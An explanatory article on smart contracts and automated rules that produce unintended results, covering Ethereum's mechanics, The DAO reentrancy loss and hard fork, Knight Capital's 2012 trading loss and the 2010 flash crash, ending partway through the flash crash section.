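# Smart contracts as autonomous code: how programmed rules produce results their authors did not intend, and who answers for them

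## What does it mean for a contract to run by itself?

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets, usually money, and moves them according to its own rules when someone calls it. A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which each keep a copy, run the same transactions and must agree on the result. People use smart contracts to lend, trade, insure and pool money without a bank or broker. The program makes each payment without a person to approve or refuse it.

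Some of these programs have paid out large sums in ways their authors never wanted, while running exactly as written. The best-known case is The DAO, an investment fund that lost 3.6 million ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in 2016. Automated trading systems on ordinary stock exchanges had caused similar losses some years earlier. Programmers, lawyers and philosophers still disagree about how fixed rules produce results nobody intended, and who should answer for them.

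### Szabo's vending machine

The term "smart contract" dates from the early 1990s, before any blockchain existed. Nick Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined one as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". The aims were to reduce malicious and accidental exceptions and the need for trusted intermediaries. In a longer essay with the same title, Szabo (1996) called these contracts "smart" because they can do more than paper ones, and added that "No use of artificial intelligence is implied."

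Szabo's model was the vending machine, which uses a simple mechanism to take coins and dispense change and a product, and which anyone with coins can use. He added that the money in the till should be less than it would cost to break the mechanism, a condition that people who repeat the comparison tend to leave out. A faulty vending machine loses a day's takings, while a smart contract can hold many millions of dollars protected by only a few hundred lines of code.

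The 1994 essay also describes a car loan in which a program hands control of the keys to the bank if the borrower stops paying. Szabo saw that this rule needed exceptions, since it would be "rude" to disable the car while it was doing 75 down the freeway. A human repossessor would not need to be told this. Szabo (1997), in *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks*, accordingly listed the "completeness of the algorithmic specification" among the limits on the promise of smart contracts.

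### Accounts, transactions and thousands of identical runs

Bitcoin, the first blockchain, could run small scripts, but they had no loops and no lasting memory, so agreements with several stages were hard to build. *Ethereum Whitepaper* (Buterin, 2014) proposed a blockchain with a general programming language built in, and the network launched the following year.

Ethereum keeps everything in accounts. The guide *Ethereum accounts* on ethereum.org, the network's documentation site, describes two types. A user's account has a private key, a long secret number, and whoever holds the key can spend from the account. A contract account has no key, and only its code controls it. Both types have a balance and a counter that stops anyone from running the same signed transaction twice. A contract account also has storage, where its code keeps data between calls.

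A transaction is a signed instruction from a user's account. It names a recipient and an amount, and it can carry extra data. Buterin describes the system as one function, APPLY(S, TX) → S′, which takes the current state of all accounts and a transaction and returns the new state. If Alice and Bob have $50 each, "send $20 from Alice to Bob" leaves Alice with $30 and Bob with $70. If the instruction were to send $70 instead, it would return an error and change nothing, because Alice has only $50. When the recipient is a contract, running its code is part of applying the transaction.

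The network charges for computation so that nobody can clog it with an endless loop. Computation is measured in gas, and the sender sets a gas limit in advance. In Buterin's worked example, the sender allows 2,000 gas at 0.001 ether per unit, and the network sets aside 2 ether. The transaction's data uses 850 gas and the code uses 187, so the sender gets back 0.963 ether for the remaining 963. If the gas had run out halfway, the network would have undone every change except the fee.

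Many computers, called nodes, run the program. Ethereum had about 13,900 of them in March 2024, according to The Block's *Ethereum's 13,900 nodes are running 1 million validators* (2024). Every full node re-executes every transaction in every block, according to the Ethereum Foundation, which is working on a way for nodes to check a short mathematical proof instead. With either method the nodes have to agree, so the program must be deterministic, meaning that the same input and starting state always give the same output. If one node ran a contract and got 3 while another got 7, agreement would break down, as the ethereum.org guide *Oracles* explains. The operator of one node therefore cannot veto a payment, because a node that declines to carry it out ends up with a ledger that the others reject.

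Buterin warned readers against taking the word "contract" too literally. He described Ethereum's contracts as more like "autonomous agents" that execute their code when "poked" than things to be "fulfilled" or "complied with". They are autonomous only in the sense that they execute without any further human decision once somebody calls them. They exercise no judgement and have no goals, and they cannot start themselves, because a contract account can act only in response to a transaction.

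### One escrow, from writing to payment

An escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller has delivered. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists it among the standard patterns for blockchain software, with a smart contract as the third party. Suppose that Ines wants to buy a used camera from Tomas, a stranger, for 2 ether. They agree on these terms:

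1. Ines pays 2 ether into the escrow.
2. If the courier reports the parcel delivered within 14 days of her payment, the escrow pays Tomas 2 ether.
3. If 14 days pass without such a report, Ines can take her 2 ether back.

A programmer writes the terms as code, and a compiler translates the code into the low-level instructions that Ethereum runs. The programmer then deploys the code, or puts it into operation, by sending a transaction that creates a contract account with its own address. Ines starts with 5 ether and Tomas with 1. The table ignores fees.

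| Day | What happens | Ines | Escrow | Tomas | What a clerk could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The programmer deploys the escrow with both addresses, the price and the tracking number | 5 | 0 | 1 | Asked what happens if the wrong item arrives |
| 1 | Ines sends 2 ether; the code checks the amount and stores the date | 3 | 2 | 1 | Queried a seller with no sales history |
| 5 | The courier's service records "delivered"; no money moves yet | 3 | 2 | 1 | Waited for Ines to open the box |
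| 5, an hour later | Tomas calls the payment function; the code finds the record and pays | 3 | 0 | 3 | Held the money because Ines had just phoned to say the box contained a brick |

Ines can complain to anyone she likes on day 5, but the code has no input for a complaint, so the payment goes through and nobody can reverse it afterwards. Users of smart contracts want this feature. The beginners' page *Introduction to smart contracts* says the main benefit is that nobody has to wait for a human to interpret or negotiate the result. Tomas has good reason to like it too, since a buyer with second thoughts cannot persuade a clerk to withhold his payment.

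The deadline is not fully automatic. If the parcel goes missing, the contract will not refund Ines on day 15 until she sends a transaction to claim the money. If a storm holds up the van until day 16, a clerk would allow two more days, but the contract lets her claim the 2 ether and still receive the camera.

The programmer could add a function that lets Ines block the payment, but then somebody would have to settle disputes, or a dishonest buyer could block every sale. *Safe Remote Purchases*, a worked example in the documentation for the Ethereum programming language Vyper, uses deposits instead. The buyer and seller together lock up four times the price, which for the camera is 8 ether. When the buyer confirms receipt, 2 ether go back to the buyer and 6 go to the seller. If the buyer refuses to confirm, both deposits stay locked. This gives both sides a reason to be honest, but the money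 also stays locked if an honest buyer can't confirm because they have fallen ill or lost their key.

### Calls to other contracts, and facts from outside

The last row of the table involves two contracts, because the escrow has to look up the delivery record in a contract that the courier's service maintains. One contract calls another by sending it a message, which makes the recipient's code run. The original transaction's gas limit covers all the code that runs as a result. In Buterin's example, contract B receives 1,000 gas, uses 600, then calls contract C, which uses 300, leaving B with 100 to finish.

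Programmers can build large services out of small parts written by strangers because contracts can call other contracts. When a contract makes such a call, it hands over control before it has finished running. If Tomas's account is a contract, paying him can run his code before the escrow finishes. The loss at The DAO depended on a call of this kind.

A smart contract cannot fetch the delivery record from a website, because two nodes that fetched it a second apart might get different data and compute different results. It needs an oracle, a service that supplies smart contracts with outside facts, usually prices. The oracle writes the fact onto the blockchain in a transaction, and from then on every node reads the same value, even if that value is wrong. If the courier's service records the wrong parcel as delivered, thousands of nodes will still process the payment.

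Buterin's example of a contract with an oracle is a hedge against swings in the price of ether. Two parties, A and B, each put in 1,000 ether, and the contract stores the dollar value of 1,000 ether. After 30 days, either party can call the contract, which sends A that dollar value in ether and B the rest. Suppose ether starts at $2, so A is due $2,000. If the price drops to $1.60, A receives 1,250 ether and B receives 750, and A has lost nothing in dollars. If it drops to $0.80, A is due 2,500 ether, but the contract holds only 2,000. Buterin's four-step outline does not cover this case. A person administering the deal would presumably give A everything, but a program needs code to do that, because a transfer larger than the balance fails.

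### Why the code usually stays as it is

A programmer who finds a mistake in the escrow on day 2 cannot correct it. The code at an address is fixed once it is deployed, though the balance and storage keep changing. The developers' version of *Introduction to smart contracts* adds that, by default, nobody can delete a contract.

*Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019), from the smart contract auditing firm Consensys Diligence, argues that a stranger can accept an offer written in code because the stranger can read the code and rely on it running unchanged. If the author could rewrite it later, the stranger would have to trust the author again. Likewise, neither Ines nor Tomas would pay into an escrow that the other could edit.

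The guide *Upgrading smart contracts* describes ways to change what a contract does after it is deployed. The most common is a proxy, a fixed contract that forwards every call to a second contract, whose address someone can replace. Upgradeable proxies seem to be uncommon. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that they made up 3% of 44 million contracts. Of the 32,186 proxies in *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024), only 583 had ever switched to new code. Both studies count contracts rather than money, so the share of funds controlled by replaceable code may be quite different.

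A contract whose code stays the same can still be affected by changes to the network it runs on. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) warned in August that a planned upgrade would change the gas cost of creating and reading stored data, and that this could affect a small number of contracts already in use.

### From intention to conditions

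Days after the loss at The DAO, Buterin (2016) wrote in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* that every theft or loss in a smart contract is a difference between implementation and intent. If the two were identical, any "theft" would be a donation. The definition is good but broad, so it helps to separate the parts. The intention is what the authors or users wanted, here that Ines gets the camera she saw and Tomas gets paid for it. The specification states, formally or informally, what the program is supposed to do, here in the three numbered terms. The implementation is the code that runs. The code also depends on the conditions in which it runs, such as the courier's records, gas prices and the other contracts it calls.

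The chain can break in three places, and the network shows no error at any of them because every node still computes the same balances.

**The code departs from the specification.** The programmer types 14 hours instead of the 14 days in the terms, and Ines takes her money back while the camera is still in the van. Someone can find this error by comparing the code with the terms, without asking Ines or Tomas.

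**The specification departs from the intention.** The courier delivers a box with a brick in it, and the code pays Tomas, as term 2 requires. Comparing the code with the terms doesn't reveal the problem, because they match. When the specification is loose, this break is hard to tell apart from the previous one. Ines could insist that "the parcel" always meant a parcel with a camera in it, and on that reading the code is wrong. If nobody wrote down terms apart from the code, it is hard to say what the code departed from.

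**Conditions change after the contract is deployed.** The courier starts to record parcels as "delivered" when they reach a local depot, so the escrow pays Tomas for a camera that Ines hasn't received. The terms and the code both made sense at deployment, and the escrow may have handled hundreds of sales without a complaint before the courier changed its practice.

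## How did The DAO lose 3.6 million ether while its code ran as written?

The DAO was a venture capital fund without managers. It took its name from the general term for any organisation run through smart contracts, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Slock.it, a start-up that wanted to make door locks that people could open remotely for rentals, wrote the code. It did not want the fund to look like its own, so it published the code for anyone to use. *Law and the Blockchain* (Rodrigues, 2018) recounts that several people deployed copies and the community picked one at random.

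The sale opened on 30 April 2016 and ran for 27 days. Buyers sent ether to the contract and received resellable tokens that gave them votes and a share of the fund. A hundred tokens cost 1 ether for the first two weeks and 1.5 ether by the end, and the contract kept the extra from late buyers in a separate account. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) reported that the fund held 11.5 million ether on 26 May, worth about $150 million, and called it the largest crowdfunding event in history. The final total was about 12 million ether, roughly a seventh of all the ether in existence.

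### How members voted, and how they could leave

Any member could propose a project by writing a contract for it and paying a deposit. Eleven people called curators kept the list of addresses that could receive money. They checked who was behind a proposal and left members to judge its business prospects. Gavin Wood, who resigned as a curator during the sale, called the work "trivial and entirely algorithmic".

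Voting lasted at least 14 days, and each member's vote counted in proportion to their tokens. A proposal needed a majority of the votes cast and a minimum turnout, which ranged from 20% for small payments to about 53% for a payment of the whole fund.

These rules left a danger that Christoph Jentzsch of Slock.it had described in the fund's white paper. Anyone with 51% of the tokens could vote to pay themselves everything. Jentzsch's answer was an exit called the split, which a single member could use alone:

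1. The member proposes a new fund and names its curator, usually themselves.
2. Seven days pass, during which other members can join.
3. The member calls the split function, and the contract moves their share of the ether into the new fund, called a child DAO, which runs the same code.
4. The child DAO goes through a 27-day funding period of its own.
5. The member proposes that the child DAO pay its whole balance to them, and votes in favour.

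The contract had no simpler way to return a member's ether. Mark and colleagues thought many members did not know this and believed they could withdraw at any time.

The terms on the fund's website also offered any explanation of the fund "for educational purposes" and stated that, if an explanation conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls and sets forth all terms of The DAO Creation". Emin Gün Sirer, a Cornell University computer scientist who co-wrote the moratorium paper, complained in Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* that the fund had no independent specification and that its code had hardly any comments to show what its developers had been thinking. That is slightly too strong, because the white paper did say that a split would move a member's own portion of the ether, but the terms ranked any such description below the code.

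### Paying first and writing it down afterwards

In a split, the contract first sent out the member's share and then reduced the member's balance in its records.

The DAO's contract sent out the share by calling another contract before the split had finished, and the attacker used that gap to request the split again. The records still showed the old balance, so the contract paid again. The Ethereum Foundation's public notice, Buterin's *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016), called this a "recursive calling vulnerability" and said the attacker had collected ether many times in a single transaction.

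The same mistake can happen with a paper ledger. Suppose a clerk holds 100 units of cash for several members, one of whom has a credit of 10. The clerk checks the book, pays, and only then records the payment. This member repeats the request each time the clerk hands over the cash, before the clerk records the payment.

| What happens | Credit in the book | Cash in the fund | Paid to the member |
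|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First request: the book shows 10, so the clerk pays 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Second request: the book still shows 10, so the clerk pays 10 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Third request: the book still shows 10, so the clerk pays 10 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| The requests stop, and the clerk writes down a credit of 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

The clerk checked the book before every payment, and the check passed every time. The member's credit is now 0, which is correct, but 20 units of other people's money are gone. The alternative is for the clerk to update the book before paying.

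| What happens | Credit in the book | Cash in the fund | Paid to the member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| First request: the book shows 10, so the clerk writes down 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The clerk pays 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Second request: the book shows 0, so the clerk refuses | 0 | 90 | 10 |

For members who asked once and waited, either order of steps gave the same result, so ordinary use of the fund would not have exposed the problem. CIO's news report *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* (2016) observed that the contract had run exactly as programmed, "although not, perhaps, exactly as intended".

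### The warnings

Mark, Zamfir and Sirer published their paper on 26 May, while the sale was still open. It listed seven concerns, mostly about incentives. Members who voted on a proposal could not sell their tokens or split until the voting closed. A member who thought a proposal would lose money could therefore leave safely before the vote closed, or vote no and be stuck in the fund if it passed. Mark, Zamfir and Sirer expected yes votes to come in steadily, and no votes to come late or not at all.

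A large investor could exploit this by waiting until the last minute and then voting for a project that paid the investor. One member had put in 888,888 ether and held 7.7% of the votes. At 20% turnout, a small proposal needed slightly more than 10% of all votes to pass, so this member already had about 77% of the votes needed. A hostile investor could also exploit the split by following a departing member into the child DAO, buying enough of it to block withdrawals, and demanding a ransom.

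"A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO" asked the curators to approve no projects until The DAO had been upgraded. It suggested a direct way for members to withdraw their ether, and a pause between the end of a vote and the payment so that members on the losing side could leave.

None of the paper's seven concerns was about the order in which the contract did its bookkeeping. A halt to new projects would not by itself have prevented the loss, because the attacker withdrew the ether through the split. It would have helped only if members had upgraded the contract within three weeks and the upgrade had also happened to fix this flaw. But the paper was right about how exposed the fund was. It warned that a bug in a smart contract, unlike one that may crash a desktop application, may make the money irrecoverable.

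On 10 June the programmer Peter Vessenes warned more specifically that recursive calls threatened many Ethereum contracts. Someone then found the flaw in The DAO's code for paying dividends, where a recipient could "drain many times his entitlement", according to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016). On 12 June Stephan Tual, a founder of Slock.it, responded on the company's blog: "This is not an issue that is putting any DAO funds at risk today."

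The split also paid first and recorded afterwards, though Tual may have been right about the dividends. Slock.it had by then corrected its published code and urged The DAO to adopt the new version, but the copy that held the money was unchanged. Under the ordinary rules, a vote had to stay open for at least 14 days, so one that opened on 12 June could not have closed before 26 June, nine days after the attack on 17 June.

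The mistake does not seem unusually careless. The designer of Solidity, the language Slock.it used for the contract, had reviewed the code, according to Sirer. Two days after the loss, Buterin published a list of known contract failures that included the same type of flaw in another project, Maker's ether-backed token.

### 17 June and the 27 days

The attacker's split took seven days to mature, so it must have been visible on the blockchain by 10 June, two days before Tual's assurance. On 17 June the attacker began moving ether into a child DAO. George Hallam, of Ethereum's communications team, asked all exchanges to pause trading in ether, as CoinDesk's *'Will ETH Survive?'* (2022) recounts. Dino Mark, first author on the moratorium paper, wrote that without a hard fork the damage would be permanent and "the ecosystem will die".

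Someone claiming to be the attacker wrote in an open letter that they had taken 3,641,694 ether and that the code allowed it. That was about 30% of the fund. Reported values ranged from about $50 million to more than $60 million, partly because the price was falling fast. Ether dropped from $20.51 on Thursday 16 June to $11.81 the following Monday, which cut the value of the ether taken from $75 million to $43 million.

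The attacker could not spend the ether yet. Like every child DAO, the new fund had a 27-day funding period, which ran until 14 July. Any payment after that would need a proposal and another vote. This delay gave everyone else time to respond, although Slock.it had not designed it to slow theft. The child DAO had a funding period because it was a copy of a fund that had needed time to sell its tokens.

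At first, the delay did little to help the other members. If they split too, their ether would go into another child DAO with the same flaw, and the attacker could follow them there. A group of programmers known as Robin Hood therefore set out "to, in essence, steal the money back", as Fortune (2016) described it. By 28 June, they had used the same flaw to move the remaining ether into a fund they controlled, according to Hacking Distributed (2016). Their requests differed from the attacker's only in what they meant to do with the money, so the code handled both in the same way.

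### Why the first plan failed

Two kinds of rule change could stop the attacker. A soft fork tightens the rules so that the network rejects some transactions it used to accept, and computers running the old software can still accept the new ledger. A hard fork permits something the old rules forbid, so the old software rejects the new ledger and the network splits unless everyone upgrades.

The Foundation first proposed a soft fork to freeze the ether. It would not reverse anything, and the miners, who then ran the computers that added new blocks of transactions to Ethereum, could lift it later. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) presented the fork as a way to gain time for the debate. It would have frozen every child DAO, including those of members who had left honestly, until another update exempted them. Miners voted by raising or lowering the limit on computation in each block, and those who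 did nothing counted as opposed. The vote would be decided at a block due on 30 June.

On 28 June Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Sirer pointed out that the freeze would expose the whole network to attack. Miners would have to run a transaction to find out whether it moved frozen ether, and if it did, they would have to discard it and collect no fee. Anyone could therefore have made the miners run useless computation without paying for it, which gas fees are supposed to prevent. Lange (2016), in *Security Alert*, confirmed the problem for the Foundation the same day and rated its severity as high. The miners reversed their votes within hours, and the deciding block passed without a freeze.

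Sirer was pleased with this outcome. In *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (Hacking Distributed, 2016), he argued that the same weakness would harm any majority of miners who tried to block transactions based on what those transactions did when they ran. Without the freeze, the remaining options were to carry out a hard fork or do nothing.

### The hard fork and the chain that stayed behind

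Under the hard fork plan, all the ether in The DAO and its child DAOs would move at block 1,920,000 to a new contract, mainly for refunds. Members could exchange every 100 tokens there for 1 ether, and the curators would distribute the extra that late buyers had paid. Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that "no decision is the right one" and announced that ether holders would decide, with one vote per ether, whether Geth, the Foundation's own software, adopted the fork by default.

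The holders voted in favour, and the fork took place on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners followed it. By the time Buterin announced the fork that day, members had already recovered about 4.5 million ether.

The fork moved ether from one set of accounts to another without a signed transaction. No single node operator could have done this, but it worked because most of them had installed software that made the transfer. People often call the fork a rollback, but it left the attacker's transactions in the ledger, along with everything other users did in the following weeks.

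A minority kept running the old software. On their chain, which they named Ethereum Classic, the fork had never happened and the attacker still had the ether. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on both chains. The Foundation put its resources into the forked chain, which kept the name Ethereum.

After the fork, transactions signed for one chain were usually valid on the other, so a person who meant to spend ether on Ethereum could accidentally spend their Classic ether too. The rescuers stopped pursuing the attacker on the Classic chain, and the attacker came away with about 3.5 million Classic ether, according to Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, a history written by the fork's opponents. In the weeks after the fork, one Classic ether traded for between 0.01 and 0.4 ether on the main chain, so the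 attacker kept some of the value taken from The DAO, but much less than before the fork.

### Were they right to fork?

The first argument for the fork is that it took little from anyone else, since the ether had not left the child DAO and no shopkeeper or exchange had accepted it in good faith. The members who wanted it back could show what they had paid. With a mistake like this in a paper contract, they could have gone to a judge, but Rodrigues points out that a contract made only of code has no gap that would let a court intervene. Only the network's users could correct the mistake. Even those who owned no DAO tokens had a reason to do so, since the price of ether had fallen by 42% in four days. Buterin called the fork a democratic decision rather than an order from the Foundation, according to IBTimes' *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin*, and anyone who disagreed could stay on the old chain.

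Opponents answered that Ethereum's chief attraction was that nobody could do this. The Foundation had advertised applications that run "without any possibility of downtime, censorship, fraud or third party interference". Ethereum Classic (2016), in its declaration of independence, asked who in a global community with many laws and beliefs "is to say what is right and wrong". In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Bitcoin developer Peter Todd asked what Buterin would say to an FBI agent who wanted help with a hacked exchange, or to a Russian official who wanted to freeze an American exchange's funds. Once developers have shown that they can intervene, they can no longer tell the authorities that they can't. Opponents also called the fork a bailout, because all users bore its risks but only The DAO's members got money back.

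The prediction that Ethereum would die without a fork is hard to test, because nobody knows how it would have fared if all of The DAO's members had been left with the loss. A chain on which the attacker kept the ether survived, and Burns (2025) was still defending its principles nine years later in *Why Ethereum Classic Endures*. But that chain was the smaller one, and most of the members had already recovered their money on the other.

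Opponents also say the fork was unnecessary because the rescuers already had 70% of the ether. *Genesis* argues that they could have kept following the attacker from one child DAO to the next until the attacker gave up. This might have worked, but volunteers would have had to keep up the chase for as long as the attacker did, and members would have been missing 30% of their money in the meantime. When the rescuers stopped on the Classic chain, the attacker got the ether. *Genesis* plausibly blames the fork for their decision to stop, but that decision also shows how much the alternative depended on a few people.

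The vote is the weakest part of the case for the fork. It was open for less than 24 hours, and Bitcoin Magazine reported that news of it appeared only in a blog post and on Twitter and Reddit. Several people at the Foundation owned DAO tokens. Holders of only 6% of all ether, about 5 million, took part in deciding what to do with 12 million. A single address cast a quarter of the votes, but it probably did not change the result. More than 85% of the votes were in favour, and if that address's votes were among them, about 80% of the rest were too. The low turnout is a more serious weakness. The 85% of miners who followed the fork do not provide independent support, because the vote had already set the default in the software that many of them ran. Todd had warned before the vote that official releases are "highly persuasive at best, coercive at worst".

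The advertised promise ruled out both fraud and interference, so it does not settle the dispute. Most members thought they were victims of fraud, and only interference could return all their ether. Ethereum Classic's supporters either gave up the promise of no fraud to keep the promise of no interference, or had to say that no fraud had taken place.

Todd's fear of further demands deserves more weight, but the interventions he feared were slow to come. *Genesis*, which gives prices from December 2021, still describes this as the first fork of its kind and "for now, the last". One likely reason is the unusual circumstance that the stolen ether had sat in one place for 33 days while people argued about it. If the attacker had been able to sell it on the first afternoon, a fork would have had to take it from the buyers.

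## How did trading programs cause huge losses in minutes?

Ethereum's users had weeks to respond to the loss at The DAO, but trading programs on stock exchanges leave much less time. They can send thousands of orders a second and build up billions of dollars of unwanted shares before anyone works out which program is at fault. A trading firm runs its programs on its own computers, so it can change them or switch them off once someone there knows which one to stop, whereas a smart contract's author usually cannot change or stop it.

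In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers still had code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official investigation did not trace the fall to a faulty program.

### Knight Capital's disused code

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of this went through SMARS, a program that routed orders to exchanges. For each customer order, which Knight called the "parent", SMARS sent one or more "child" orders to wherever it could find shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, published its reconstruction of what went wrong as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

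SMARS had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter added up the shares already traded so that Power Peg would stop when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another application. Nobody retested Power Peg or noticed that it would no longer stop when an order was full. The fault did no harm for the next seven years because Power Peg was idle.

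In 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg in the router. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once turned Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" would now start the code for the new scheme on an updated server, but would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

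Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The missed server alone would not have caused the loss. If Knight had left the counter in place, the eighth server would have handled orders in an outdated way but stopped once each was filled. Power Peg would have stayed idle if Knight had chosen a new flag.

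### Forty-five minutes on 1 August

From about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before any damage occurred, some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the code that later caused the damage. A group of Knight's staff had received 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

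When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg. Suppose a customer wants 300 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time:

| Child order | Shares bought so far | With the counter in place | With the counter moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | The count is 100 of 300, so the router sends another order | The router sends another order |
| Second | 200 | The count is 200 of 300, so the router sends another order | The router sends another order |
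| Third | 300 | The count is 300 of 300, so the router stops | The router sends another order |
| Fourth | 400 | | The router sends another order |

Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. With its counter gone, Power Peg sent each new order without checking anything, whereas the DAO's contract had checked a balance that was out of date.

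When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", which Knight used partly to hold trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm when a position passed them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

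Knight had no procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. SMARS kept trading while Knight's technicians looked for the problem. It was reasonable to suspect the new code, since this was its first day of full use, and in one attempted fix the technicians removed it from the seven servers where it was working. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". Without the new code, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too, causing losses on orders that Knight had been handling correctly.

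By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the open, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, or 19,000 for each customer order. In 80 of the stocks, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not have and would need to buy back.

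Knight's trading had also moved the prices. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that has to undo such trades tends to lose money, because it bought at prices its own buying had pushed up and sold at prices its own selling had pushed down, and those prices tend to move back once it stops. Knight's eventual loss was about 7% of the two positions combined. Other investors who traded during those minutes got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

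### Why Knight paid $12 million

The SEC penalised Knight under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule requires a broker to have controls that block orders that would exceed a preset capital limit, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

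Knight had controls where customers' orders came in, but not enough at the last point before orders reached the exchanges. One control limited the price of child orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as all 212 had. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. Any such comparison would have revealed the problem, even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed, because the router sent out millions of orders after receiving only 212.

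Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and judged them good enough. The staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

Knight had another chance to check its systems after a smaller accident in October 2011. One of its trading desks ran a weekend test and then mistakenly kept using the test data to quote prices when the market opened on Monday, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. The SEC criticised this narrow response with good reason, since a checklist item about test data could not have caught a missed server, while a firm-wide limit on capital could have contained both errors.

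The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation.

In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule. The settlement also covered short sales that SMARS had made without labelling them properly or arranging to borrow the shares. The SEC called Knight's violations willful, which in American securities law means only that a firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

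The SEC's penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. The SEC penalized the firm for failing to limit the damage that a coding mistake could do, so a firm that missed the same server but had adequate controls might not have faced charges. The SEC said the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

### The flash crash: a sale that followed volume

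On 6 May 2010, American share prices had been falling for most of the day, largely because of the debt crisis in Greece, when they collapsed shortly after 2:40 p.m. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 1,000 points at its lowest, and most of the sudden drop took less than five minutes. The index partly recovered and closed down 347.80 points, or 3.2%, according to the SEC chairman's testimony that month.

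The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 that day. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash*, a study of E-mini trading by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

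At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

The rule was sensible because a large seller who floods a quiet market drives down the price it gets. The program therefore sold slowly when few others were trading and faster when many were. According to a statement quoted by Benefits Canada, a magazine on pensions and investment, traders generally treat high volume as a sign that a market can absorb large orders. But on 6 May, according to the same statement, higher volume "did not necessarily mean better liquidity". Liquidity is the ease of trading without moving the price much.

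Volume counts every time a contract changes hands, so it can rise even when nobody wants to keep the contracts. Over the three previous days, E-mini volume averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. Suppose ordinary trading stays at 6,000 contracts a minute, while fast traders buy whatever the program sells and resell each contract five times among themselves within the minute.

| Minute | Ordinary trading | The program sells | Resales | Total volume |
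|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 540 | 2,700 | 9,240 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 832 | 4,160 | 10,992 |

In the second minute the program sells 9% of 6,000, or 540 contracts. The resales bring the total volume to 9,240, so in the third minute it sells 9% of 9,240, or 832. Its sales have risen by 54%, although no new investor has bought. The calculation does not include the price, so a falling price cannot slow the program down.

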